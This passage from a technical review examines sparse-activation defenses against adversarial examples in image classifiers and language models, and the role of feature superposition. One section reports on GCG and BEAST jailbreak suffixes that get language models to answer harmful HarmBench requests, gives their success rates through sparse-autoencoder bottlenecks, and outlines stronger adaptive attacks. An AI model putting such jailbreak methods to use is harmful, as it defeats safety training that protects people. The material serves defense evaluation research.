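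More averaging would not help if the gradients left out the input's effect on which unit wins, as they did with SAP. In a block with values 5.0 and 4.9, whose units the next layer weights by +3 and −3, the first unit wins 52% of the time. If the attacker holds each winner fixed while differentiating, the average slope of the output with respect to the first unit's value is 0.52 × 3, or about 1.6. But raising that value also makes the first unit win more often, and each time it wins instead of the second, the output is about +15 instead of −15. The true slope of the average output is therefore about 9.0, nearly six times as large. Panousis and colleagues do not explain how their attacks differentiated through the draw, so it is unclear whether they had this problem.

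An adaptive attacker could avoid both problems by replacing each block's random output with its average:

$$\bar y_u = q_u h_u .$$

This average is a smooth function of the block's values, and it accounts for how the chances of winning change with them. The attacker could use it in the backward pass alone, as in BPDA, or build adversarial examples on a network made entirely of such averages and transfer them to the real one. The replacement gives the exact average for a single block but only an approximation in a deep network, because the winners in later layers depend on the earlier layers. A similar substitution reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

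No independent re-evaluation of either LWTA paper appears to have been published, so their claims have been neither confirmed nor refuted. Given the warning signs, much of the reported robustness probably comes from gradient masking, but showing this would require a successful attack.

Leaderboards do not settle the matter either. RobustBench accepts only models that classify images without randomness or an optimization loop. The ban on randomness rules out stochastic LWTA networks, and the ban on optimization loops seems to rule out the competitive sparse-coding layers in LCANets. The archived Papers With Code 2 ranking *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10* still lists the LWTA network first, with 82.6%.

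### Flattening small variations around the mean

MeanSparse is a deterministic add-on for networks that have already been adversarially trained. It leaves the weights unchanged and inserts an extra operation next to the activation functions. The stated rationale is that small variations of a feature around its mean matter little to the classifier but give the attacker many small effects to add up.

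For a feature value a from a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the operation is

$$M(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number α sets the width of the flattened band. (The published formula states the condition for the operation's output, but it makes sense only for the input.)

With a mean of 0.40, a standard deviation of 0.20 and α = 0.25, every value between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.40:

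| Before | Distance from the mean | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An attacker who raises a feature from 0.38 to 0.41 has no effect on the next layer. The flattened values are constant, though not zero, so their contribution does not depend on the image. MeanSparse is sparse only in the sense that some values equal their mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, this example flattens 20% of them and lets the rest through.

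The rule comes from an ℓ0 penalty, which charges a fixed price γ for every value that differs from its mean. Suppose that one wants to replace a with a value w that is close to it but also cheap:

$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2 + \gamma\,[w \ne \mu].$$

The bracket is 1 if w differs from the mean and 0 otherwise. The objective equals γ at w = a and (a − μ)²/2 at w = μ, and any other w gives a value above γ. The minimum is therefore at the mean when |a − μ| is less than √(2γ). MeanSparse sets this threshold to ασ, so channels that vary more get wider bands.

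### What happened to the gains

MeanSparse's designers applied it to networks that were already at or near the top of RobustBench, and AutoAttack reported gains on each. RobustBench also lists a "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any reported attack has reached. For three MeanSparse networks, this figure comes from APGD combined with BPDA:

| Dataset and base network | Base, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
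|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. The budget is 8/255 throughout. Clean accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point in all three cases.

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of these three networks by 1.0 to 2.1 points. Under APGD with BPDA, their robust accuracy was 0.6, 2.1 and 0.4 points lower than that of the base networks without MeanSparse. If anything, this comparison favours MeanSparse, because the base networks' figures come from AutoAttack's full ensemble. The whole apparent gain was therefore gradient masking. The small losses suggest that MeanSparse does slight harm, although 0.6 points is only 61 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

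RobustBench does not name who ran the BPDA attacks. For several other models, it notes that the best-known figure comes from the original evaluation, but it includes no such note here.

As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16, the first base network in the table, therefore held the CIFAR-10 record with 73.71%, and MeanSparse on the same network was second. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the base network also ranked ahead of its MeanSparse version, with 42.66% after a later attack lowered its score by 0.01 points.

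On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, MeanSparse reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.56% to 62.12% at a budget of 4/255. Its first version had reported only 59.64%. On the three CIFAR networks, MeanSparse's accuracy was 2.2 to 3.1 points lower under APGD with BPDA than under AutoAttack. A drop of that size on ImageNet would remove most or all of the 2.56-point gain, so the AutoAttack result alone is not enough to establish it.

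### A sign of masking in the leaderboard

RobustBench's stated aim is to separate real progress in robustness from overestimates. The two accuracy columns in its CIFAR-10 table help because a large gap between them usually means that AutoAttack missed a weakness in the defense.

For conventional adversarially trained networks, the best known estimate of robust accuracy is usually equal to AutoAttack's and at most 0.13 points below it. For the two MeanSparse networks, it is 2.2 and 3.1 points below. Another network adds a component based on differential equations to a base network from 2021. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an attack that combined AutoAttack with adversarial examples transferred from the base network. The base network had 66.56%, so an apparent gain of almost five points became a loss of more than two.

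RobustBench's k-WTA entry shows that even the best known estimate of a network's robust accuracy can be too high. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of that network, a DenseNet-121, to 18.50%. One APGD run and 30 restarts of Square Attack then lowered it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' smoothed attack had lowered the accuracy of a different k-WTA network to 0.16%.

### Why the flat band gives little protection

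Inside the flat band, the output is constant, so the gradient is zero. An ordinary gradient-based attack therefore gets no gradient from these features, even those so close to the edge that a small perturbation would move them out of the band. If a fifth of the features in every layer fall in the band, the gradient is incomplete throughout the network. BPDA restores the missing part by treating MeanSparse as the identity function in the backward pass. This is a good approximation because MeanSparse never changes a value by more than ασ, or 0.05 in the example.

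The band blocks some shifts but amplifies others. Suppose the attacker can raise each feature by 0.03. Raising a value from 0.41 to 0.44 leaves the output at 0.40. Raising a value from 0.44 to 0.47 takes it out of the band, so the output jumps from 0.40 to 0.47, more than twice the attacker's change. Raising a value from 0.33 to 0.36 brings it into the band, which moves the output from 0.33 to 0.40.

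These effects nearly cancel. If the values are spread evenly over a range much wider than the band, raising all of them by 0.03 raises the outputs by 0.03 on average, the same as without MeanSparse. If they follow the normal distribution from the example, the average rise is only about 0.4% smaller. An attacker who can mainly target features near an edge could do better with MeanSparse than without it. This calculation covers one layer and assumes the attacker can move every feature in the harmful direction, but it shows why flattening small variations need not reduce their total effect.

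MeanSparse's jumps are much smaller than those of a k-WTA network. A feature at the edge of the band jumps by ασ, whereas a k-WTA unit jumps from zero to the value of the weakest winner. This may be why BPDA worked on MeanSparse without the thousands of noisy copies that Tramèr and colleagues needed for k-WTA.

### Thresholds without jumps

A soft threshold, like the one in the locally competitive algorithm, removes the jumps because its output rises gradually from zero once the input passes the threshold. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) uses this operation in a network whose layers compute sparse codes. The network's designers attacked it with BPDA, replacing the soft threshold with the identity function in the backward pass, and found that robustness remained stable.

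This result is meaningful evidence for the defense, because MeanSparse lost its gains under a similar attack. However, the defense's designers ran the test themselves, and the identity function may approximate some thresholds less accurately than others.

They also compared the network's gradients with finite-difference estimates and found that the error did not grow with the number of layers. This check is less informative because, if the finite-difference step is very small, both methods give a slope of zero for a value well inside a flat region. MeanSparse would usually pass this check too, since a tiny step rarely crosses the edge of a band. The comparison would need steps about as large as the changes an attack makes.

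### How much of the robustness comes from adversarial training

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but none under attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network gets 44.04% right under attack, and the current record is almost 30 points higher. Most of that increase comes from larger networks, better training methods and extra or synthetic images.

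Even before the BPDA attack, MeanSparse seemed to add less robustness than scaling up adversarial training did. It seemed to add 1.6 points to the record network, which without MeanSparse was already 2.1 points above a smaller network from the same paper, a WideResNet-82-8 with 71.59%. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that adversarial training with much larger networks and datasets raised ℓ∞ robustness by 11.4 points over the previous best.

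The LWTA results don't allow the same separation. Panousis and colleagues compared their adversarially trained LWTA networks with ReLU networks of the same size, which differ in both sparsity and randomness. A version with deterministic winners, trained in the same way, would isolate the effect of sparsity. It would also meet AutoAttack's assumption that a network always gives the same output for a given input.

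RobustBench also offers a rough comparison of sparse and dense weights. HYDRA, a method for pruning adversarially trained networks, reaches 57.14% with a WideResNet-28-10. A dense network of the same architecture, also trained with additional unlabelled images, reaches 59.53%. HYDRA is meant to make robust networks smaller, so a loss of about two points may be acceptable.

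## Sparse autoencoders inserted into language models

MeanSparse adds a sparse operation to a trained image classifier without changing its weights. The same kind of add-on is available for language models, because interpretability researchers have trained and published sparse autoencoders for many of them. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted these autoencoders into six models and reported that the median success rate of a strong attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%.

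The study's attacker optimized against the complete defended model, which some designers of image defenses did not do. But on half of the models this attack did no better than no attack, and the study does not measure whether the defended models could still do ordinary tasks. No other group appears to have published a replication or an attack on the defense.

### A bottleneck inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list h as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then turns z back into an approximation of h:

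$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The function σ sets weak features to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the atoms of a learned dictionary. Training makes ĥ resemble h while keeping few features active. In Gemma-2 9B, h has 3,584 numbers. Saiyed and colleagues used a dictionary with about 16,000 features, of which between 11 and 310 are active for a typical token, depending on the version of the dictionary.

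Researchers usually run an SAE alongside a model to study it. As a defense, the SAE replaces the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, so later layers receive only what a few active features can express. Bakiskan and colleagues' image front end is similar, but it also quantizes the sparse code, and its classifier is trained on that code. An SAE passes on the exact strength of each active feature, which an attacker can still adjust, and the later layers were not trained on ĥ.

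An attacker may also be able to choose which features the SAE keeps active. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that small changes to the input text could manipulate SAE features across several models, SAEs and datasets.

### Attack success with and without the autoencoder

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce an answer it was trained to refuse. The attacks in this study add a short suffix of tokens to a harmful request, with a limit on the suffix's length but not on how visible the change is. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then computes the actual loss for the candidates. A second attack, BEAST, searches using the model's output probabilities and needs no gradients. Automatic classifiers judge whether the answers are harmful.

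Saiyed and colleagues used about 218 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, for each model and condition. They compared requests without a suffix, suffixes optimized on the undefended model, and suffixes optimized with the SAE in place. These are the success rates for GCG, where a "transferred" suffix comes from the same model without its SAE:

| Model and SAE layer | Undefended, no suffix | Undefended, own suffix | SAE, no suffix | SAE, transferred suffix | SAE, own suffix |
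|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, 12 | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B, 19 | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B, 34 | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, 19 | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50 | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 16 | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

The medians of the two "own suffix" columns are 53.2% and 20.0%, slightly different from the headline figures.

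As expected, suffixes optimized through the SAE beat transferred ones on the Gemma models, by a factor of four on Gemma-2 9B. A test with only transferred suffixes would therefore have greatly overstated the defense's strength. On both LLaMA models, transferred suffixes did better. With the SAE in place, the 8B model answered 26.1% of the plain requests harmfully but only 14.2% of those with a suffix designed to break it. The attacker could have done better by leaving the suffix out, so the 14.2% rate is better evidence of a weak attack than of a robust model.

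A fairer estimate uses the attacker's best option of the three on each model. The median success rate with the SAE is then 25.0%, so the SAE still halves the attacker's success. Evaluations of image defenses usually count an attack as successful if any option works, and doing the same for each request here could raise the rate further.

Inserting the SAE lowered BEAST's median success rate from 19.35% to 9.7%. But BEAST was also less successful than plain requests with no attack, which had medians of 25.6% without the SAE and 13.1% with it.

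### Suffixes transferred between models

Saiyed and colleagues also tested whether a suffix optimized on one model works on others. For GCG, the median transfer success rate was 8.75% between undefended models and 2.65% between defended ones. Suffixes from undefended models succeeded 7.50% of the time on defended models, which is hard to distinguish from 8.75% given the overlapping confidence intervals.

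These rates are weak evidence about robustness to a competent attacker. Plain requests succeeded 30.9% of the time on average without an SAE and 16.0% with one, so adding a suffix taken from another model usually made the request less effective.

### More active features, more successful attacks

The best evidence that sparsity matters comes from an experiment on Gemma-2 9B with the SAE at layer 20. Suffixes transferred from the undefended model succeeded more often as the average number of active features rose: 0.9% of the time with 11 features, 3.2% with 36, 14.4% with 68, 15.6% with 138 and 21.2% with 310.

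But even the least sparse SAE cut attack success by 56 points from the undefended model's 77.3%, and reducing the number of features from 310 to 11 cut it by only another 20 points. Most of the protection therefore came from inserting any SAE. The experiment also didn't test suffixes optimized through each SAE, which were four times as successful as transferred ones in the main test of this model.

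Saiyed and colleagues report the same trend on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, where attacks succeeded on 0.5% of about 218 requests with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256, a rise from one success to five. The choice of SAE mattered far more. In the main test, which used an SAE from a different source at the same layer, transferred suffixes succeeded 22.5% of the time.

The SAE's position also had a large effect. On Gemma-2 9B, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% at layer 35. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 31.6% at layer 3, 0.0% at layer 7 and 59.6% at layer 23, compared with 58.8% for the undefended model. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers offer the best compromise between robustness and normal behavior.

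### The bottleneck explanation

Saiyed and colleagues propose that the SAE acts as a "representational bottleneck" that leaves the attacker fewer useful directions. They support this with measurements of the GCG attack. On LLaMA 8B, inserting the SAE raised the similarity of gradients at successive steps from 0.50 to 0.80. It also raised the final loss, which the attacker tries to lower, from 0.82 to 1.08. Gemma-2 9B showed similar changes. The gradients also became concentrated in slightly fewer directions on LLaMA, but not on Gemma, where the effective number of directions was 1.85 without the SAE and 1.84 with it.

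They also found that different adversarial suffixes activate many of the same features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.36 between suffixes, 0.33 between random texts, and 0.09 between suffixes and random texts. They take the overlap between suffixes as a sign that attacks converge on a shared set of features, but the suffixes are hardly more alike than random texts are.

Giving an attacker full access to gradients doesn't rule out gradient masking, as the attacks on k-winners-take-all networks showed. The paper nevertheless cites that access as its reason for saying that "robustness does not arise from gradient masking". It attributes the robustness to the SAE making effective suffixes harder for gradient-based methods to find, which is also what gradient masking does.

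The measurements suggest that any masking differs from that in a k-winners-take-all network, where gradients should change erratically from step to step. Here the gradients became more consistent, though they could still be consistently wrong about which tokens to replace. One test would be to compare the change in loss that the gradient predicts for a replacement with the actual change.

### Testing the attack by the standard of the image cases

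The attacker's gradients passed through the SAE itself, with no smoother substitute, so features just below the cutoff contributed nothing to them. The outputs of the Gemma SAEs and those in the LLaMA sparsity experiment jump when a feature crosses the cutoff, although the paper describes σ as a ReLU, which has no jumps. The Gemma SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a published collection that uses a JumpReLU, which passes a feature at full strength as soon as it exceeds a threshold. The SAEs in the LLaMA sparsity experiment keep only the top k features.

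BPDA with the identity function usually beat the exact derivative against wavelet front ends. It is an obvious choice here too, since the SAE's output ĥ is meant to resemble its input h. An attacker could also pass gradients through more features than the SAE keeps, as Bakiskan and colleagues did. Saiyed and colleagues report neither attack.

They also don't report an attack on a smoothed loss. GCG depends less on good gradients than PGD does, because it computes the real loss of each shortlisted replacement. Poor gradients make the shortlist worse, but GCG can still find a good replacement if the list contains one. BEAST needs no gradients, but it was too weak here to provide an independent check, as Square Attack does for images.

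Saiyed and colleagues also increased the number of GCG steps from 500 to 1,500 on 50 requests. Suffixes optimized on the undefended models became no more effective against the defended ones, and the paper concludes that longer optimization does not easily bypass the bottleneck. This is a weak test, because the extra steps did not target the defended models. Suffixes optimized through LLaMA 8B's SAE improved from 24% to 64% when applied to the undefended model, so the search through the SAE was far from finished after the 500 steps used in the main test. The paper does not report how well these longer-trained suffixes worked on the defended model.

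### Robustness or damage

Two results suggest that part of the gain may come from the model losing the ability to write coherent answers, including harmful ones.

Suffixes optimized through LLaMA 70B's SAE succeeded 42.7% of the time on the model without the SAE, almost as often as suffixes made for that model, but only 5.5% of the time on the model with it. The suffixes could evidently overcome the model's training to refuse. They may have failed with the SAE in place because the model started to comply but gave a poor answer.

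The other result comes from 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts. The HarmBench classifier classified 23.2% of answers as harmful without SAEs and 16.0% with them, though the confidence intervals overlap. The models with SAEs were no more likely to refuse, according to a simpler test that looks only for refusal phrases. About 96% of answers without SAEs and 97% with them contained no such phrases.

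Measuring the loss in ordinary performance would help separate the two explanations, but Saiyed and colleagues report no general benchmark. They measure normal behavior by the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix, which doesn't test whether a model has become worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. SAE researchers routinely run a more direct test. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this at layer 20 of Gemma 9B, the layer used in the sparsity experiment. It split the reconstruction error into a linear function of h and a remainder, and found that both made the predictions worse.

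The errors can be large even when an SAE seems accurate. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) note that a few huge values often put most of the variation in h along a single direction, which is easy to reconstruct. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active features missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside it, so the typical length of the error was 35% to 57% of the typical length of the variation there.

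### A control for reconstruction error

Disturbing a model's activations may be enough to stop a suffix from working, whether or not the disturbance is sparse. Saiyed and colleagues cite Smoothed Embeddings, a defense that adds random noise to the model's input and reduced GCG's success on another model, Vicuna, from 94% to 0%. The sparsity experiment can't rule out that SAEs work for the same reason, because allowing fewer features normally also increases the reconstruction error, which disturbs the activations more.

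Saiyed and colleagues did not run two useful controls. The first would add random noise to h, with the same average length as the SAE's error, and repeat the attacks. If attack success fell just as far, sparsity would not explain the drop. The second would use an SAE with random atoms to test whether the learned features matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. So even if an SAE does protect a model, the features it learned may not be the reason.

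*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers indirect evidence from images. It replaced activations inside CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with SAE reconstructions. In four tests, the model still classified 86% to 99% of clean images correctly, but it got only 1% to 11% of the adversarial images right, compared with none without the SAEs. The SAEs largely preserved normal behavior but let most of the attack through. This result may not carry over to language models because an attacker has to replace whole tokens in text, unlike in images.

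### Defenses that adjust selected features

Most other SAE-based defenses steer the model by changing selected features and do not force everything through a sparse code. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, look for features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shift them back by a fixed amount Δ. They then add the reconstruction error back, so the result is

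$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,W_{dec}(m \odot \Delta),$$

where m selects the features and α sets the strength of the shift. The added term is the same for every input. This defense, CC-Delta, therefore uses the SAE only to choose a direction and is not a bottleneck.

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta, a defense that uses an SAE, on four models against 13 attacks. They also measured its effect on knowledge, instruction following and fluency, and found that it mainly harmed instruction following. One of the attacks was adaptive, with another language model rewriting the prompt in response to the defended model's answers. Under this attack, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than a similar method without an SAE. They report no attack that used the defended model's gradients.

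Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, later measured how widely the activation of each feature selected by CC-Delta depends on the preceding text. They found that most of the effective features respond to position rather than harmful intent. An attacker might evade such features by changing the prompt's layout, although Assogba and colleagues found that the defense also worked against several types of attack that were not used to build it.

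*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening features linked to refusal made the model resist more jailbreaks but perform worse on several benchmarks, even with safe inputs. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* claims that its method preserves ordinary performance and holds up under black-box attacks and attacks with partial knowledge of the model. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that changing a model's activations directly could restore suppressed behavior while the chosen SAE features stayed fixed, mainly through the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

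For comparison, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tested a steering defense that uses no SAE. Attack success rose from 7.10% to 12.55% when the suffixes were optimized with the defense in place, and to 15.54% when the attack also explicitly accounted for the steering.

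## Whether sparse activations reduce superposition

The case for using sparse defenses against interference has three steps:

1. Interference between features in superposition causes some of a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples.
2. Making activations sparse reduces this interference.
3. Making activations sparse therefore makes a network more robust.

Experiments on small networks support the claim that interference between features causes adversarial examples, but the evidence from larger networks is mixed. The claim that sparse activations reduce superposition is weaker, because setting activations to zero does not change the directions in which a network stores its features, and an attacker can influence which activations stay nonzero. The failed defenses are therefore strong evidence against sparsity as a source of robustness, but weak evidence about the role of interference.

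### How overlap helps an attacker

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden units and then try to reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column w_i of W is the direction that stores feature i, so the matrix WᵀW contains the overlap between every pair of directions. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the readout of feature j changes, before the ReLU, by

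$$\sum_i (w_j^\top w_i)\,\delta_i .$$

With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest possible change is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. If the directions have length one and are all at right angles, this is just ε. If M directions of length one are spread evenly over m dimensions, the sum of squares is M/m and the largest change is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{M/m}.$$

For the pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, this is 1.58ε. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is 2.24ε.

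### Thirty toy networks

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks of this type, each with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They varied feature density, the chance that a feature is present in a given input, from 1.0 down to 0.1. Lower density leads a network to store more features, so they could control superposition indirectly. They measured superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden units.

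In their main attack, Gorton and Lewis added a little noise to the input and took one gradient step, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. They compared each network's vulnerability with that of the network trained at density 1.0, which has no superposition. Vulnerability rose with features per dimension. They also repeated the experiment with the attack of Elhage and colleagues, which calculates the best perturbation for each output feature from the overlaps between features, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension.

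Vulnerability to the gradient attack dipped at the densities where features form opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. A plausible reason is that each feature in such a pair interferes only with its opposite, pushing that feature's readout below zero, and the ReLU then sets the negative value to zero.

Networks of different densities are hard to compare because changing the density changes the test inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, because fewer of their output ReLUs are on. They trained a second set of networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same density, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

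Features per dimension is an imperfect measure because it depends on the scale of the weights, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If adversarial training multiplied every weight by 0.9, features per dimension would fall by 19% without any change in the angles between features. Shrinkage could account for part of the effect, but it is unlikely to explain a halving of the overlaps, since shrinkage that large would also halve the strength with which the network reconstructs each feature.

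The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their features per dimension predicted, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too. Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions but arrange them differently. In both, the directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 pushes along their difference, (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1), it is at right angles to this push and plays no part in the attack. If class 3 points along (1, −1), the attack strongly suppresses class 3's inputs.

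### A task with a known correct answer

Stevinson and colleagues tested the interference claim on a task in which the correct label can be recalculated after an attack. (An earlier version of their paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, is the source of the CLIP test in the previous section.) Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through a small number of hidden units. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

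When there were as many hidden units as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer units, the class directions had to overlap, and robust accuracy fell quickly as more classes shared each unit:

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
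| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each row also adds classes from left to right, which itself makes the task harder. Comparing the rows helps to separate this effect from that of crowding. The network with two units kept 11.1% accuracy on eight classes, while the one with five units kept 87.2% on ten, so crowding seems to matter much more than the number of classes.

The attacks also had the form that interference predicts. To turn class s into class t, the best ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to

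$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s),$$

where W_e is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden units, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. PGD does not use this formula, but its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

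These experiments show that superposition can be enough to create adversarial examples, but not that it causes most of them in practice. A linear network with known features has few other weaknesses, so removing the overlaps between features can make it fully robust. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause.

### Mixed evidence from image classifiers

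Reducing overlap helped a real image classifier much less. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. Widening this layer from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, close to the 0.11 for ten directions spaced as far apart as possible.

Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the clean images that the network classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly constant robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of limited capacity. But removing most of the overlap in the last layer also did not make the network robust.

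The correlation between the overlaps and a perturbation's effect on classes other than the original and new labels was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten. In these classifiers, overlap in the last layer seems to determine what an attack looks like more than whether it succeeds. Earlier layers may still contain a lot of interference, or the attacks may exploit a different weakness.

Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They could not control it directly, so they compared networks that had been adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because an SAE has more difficulty when many features share the same space. However,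 adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy and may lead a network to ignore fine detail. An SAE would then have less information to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much.

Using a different measure, Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could also increase superposition. They train an SAE on a layer and calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation. The effective number of features, F, and the measure of superposition, ψ, are then

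$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i},\qquad \psi=F/N,$$

where N is the number of units. A value of ψ above 1 means that the layer carries more effective features than it has units. On toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

They applied it to networks adversarially trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a harder set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. In two-class tasks, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. In ten-class tasks, it could lower the number by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many. These results contradict the simple prediction that a network must reduce superposition to become robust.

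The two ResNet-18 results need not conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training tends towards fewer features on harder tasks.

Their measure also depends on how evenly activation is spread across features, so it doesn't measure overlap directly. If four features each account for 25% of a layer's activation, F is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, F is only about 2.6, even if the four directions haven't changed. An increase in F may therefore mean that a network uses its features more evenly, not that they interfere more. This complicates tests of sparse defenses, because discarding small activations changes the shares, and so changes F, even when the feature directions stay fixed.

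### What happens to the overlaps when values become zero

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features, A, B and C, in directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Their overlaps form the matrix

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5 & -0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each readout is the corresponding row of G multiplied by the feature strengths. Assume, generously, that a sparse rule can rank the features by their true strengths and let only the strongest through. This is how it affects the readout of A:

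| Input | Strengths of A, B, C | Readout of A, all pass | Readout of A, strongest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 1.00, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Near tie | 0, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Near tie after an attack | 0, 0.98, 1.00 | −0.01 | −0.50 |

When there is a clear winner, the rule removes interference. In the near tie, B and C almost cancel each other's effect on A, so the rule makes the interference worse by discarding one of them. An attacker who changes B and C by 0.02 each can then move the readout of A by 1.00, compared with 0.02 without the rule.

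G is the same in all three rows. The rule only determines which columns of G contribute to the readouts, and near a tie the attacker can choose between them.

Because a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) layer ranks units rather than features, it can also make an absent feature look as strong as a present one. In the same layer, feature B alone at strength 1 gives the two units the values 0.50 and 0.87. The readouts of A, B and C are then 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so B is the strongest. If the layer keeps only the larger unit, the readouts become 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and B can no longer be distinguished from C, even though C is absent.

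Many of the sparse defenses could not have changed how features overlap in the network they protected, because they left its weights unchanged. These include stochastic activation pruning (SAP), MeanSparse and the SAEs inserted into language models. An SAE gives each feature its own entry in a sparse code, where features don't overlap, but it then converts the code back into the original activation space, so the later layers still receive overlapping features.

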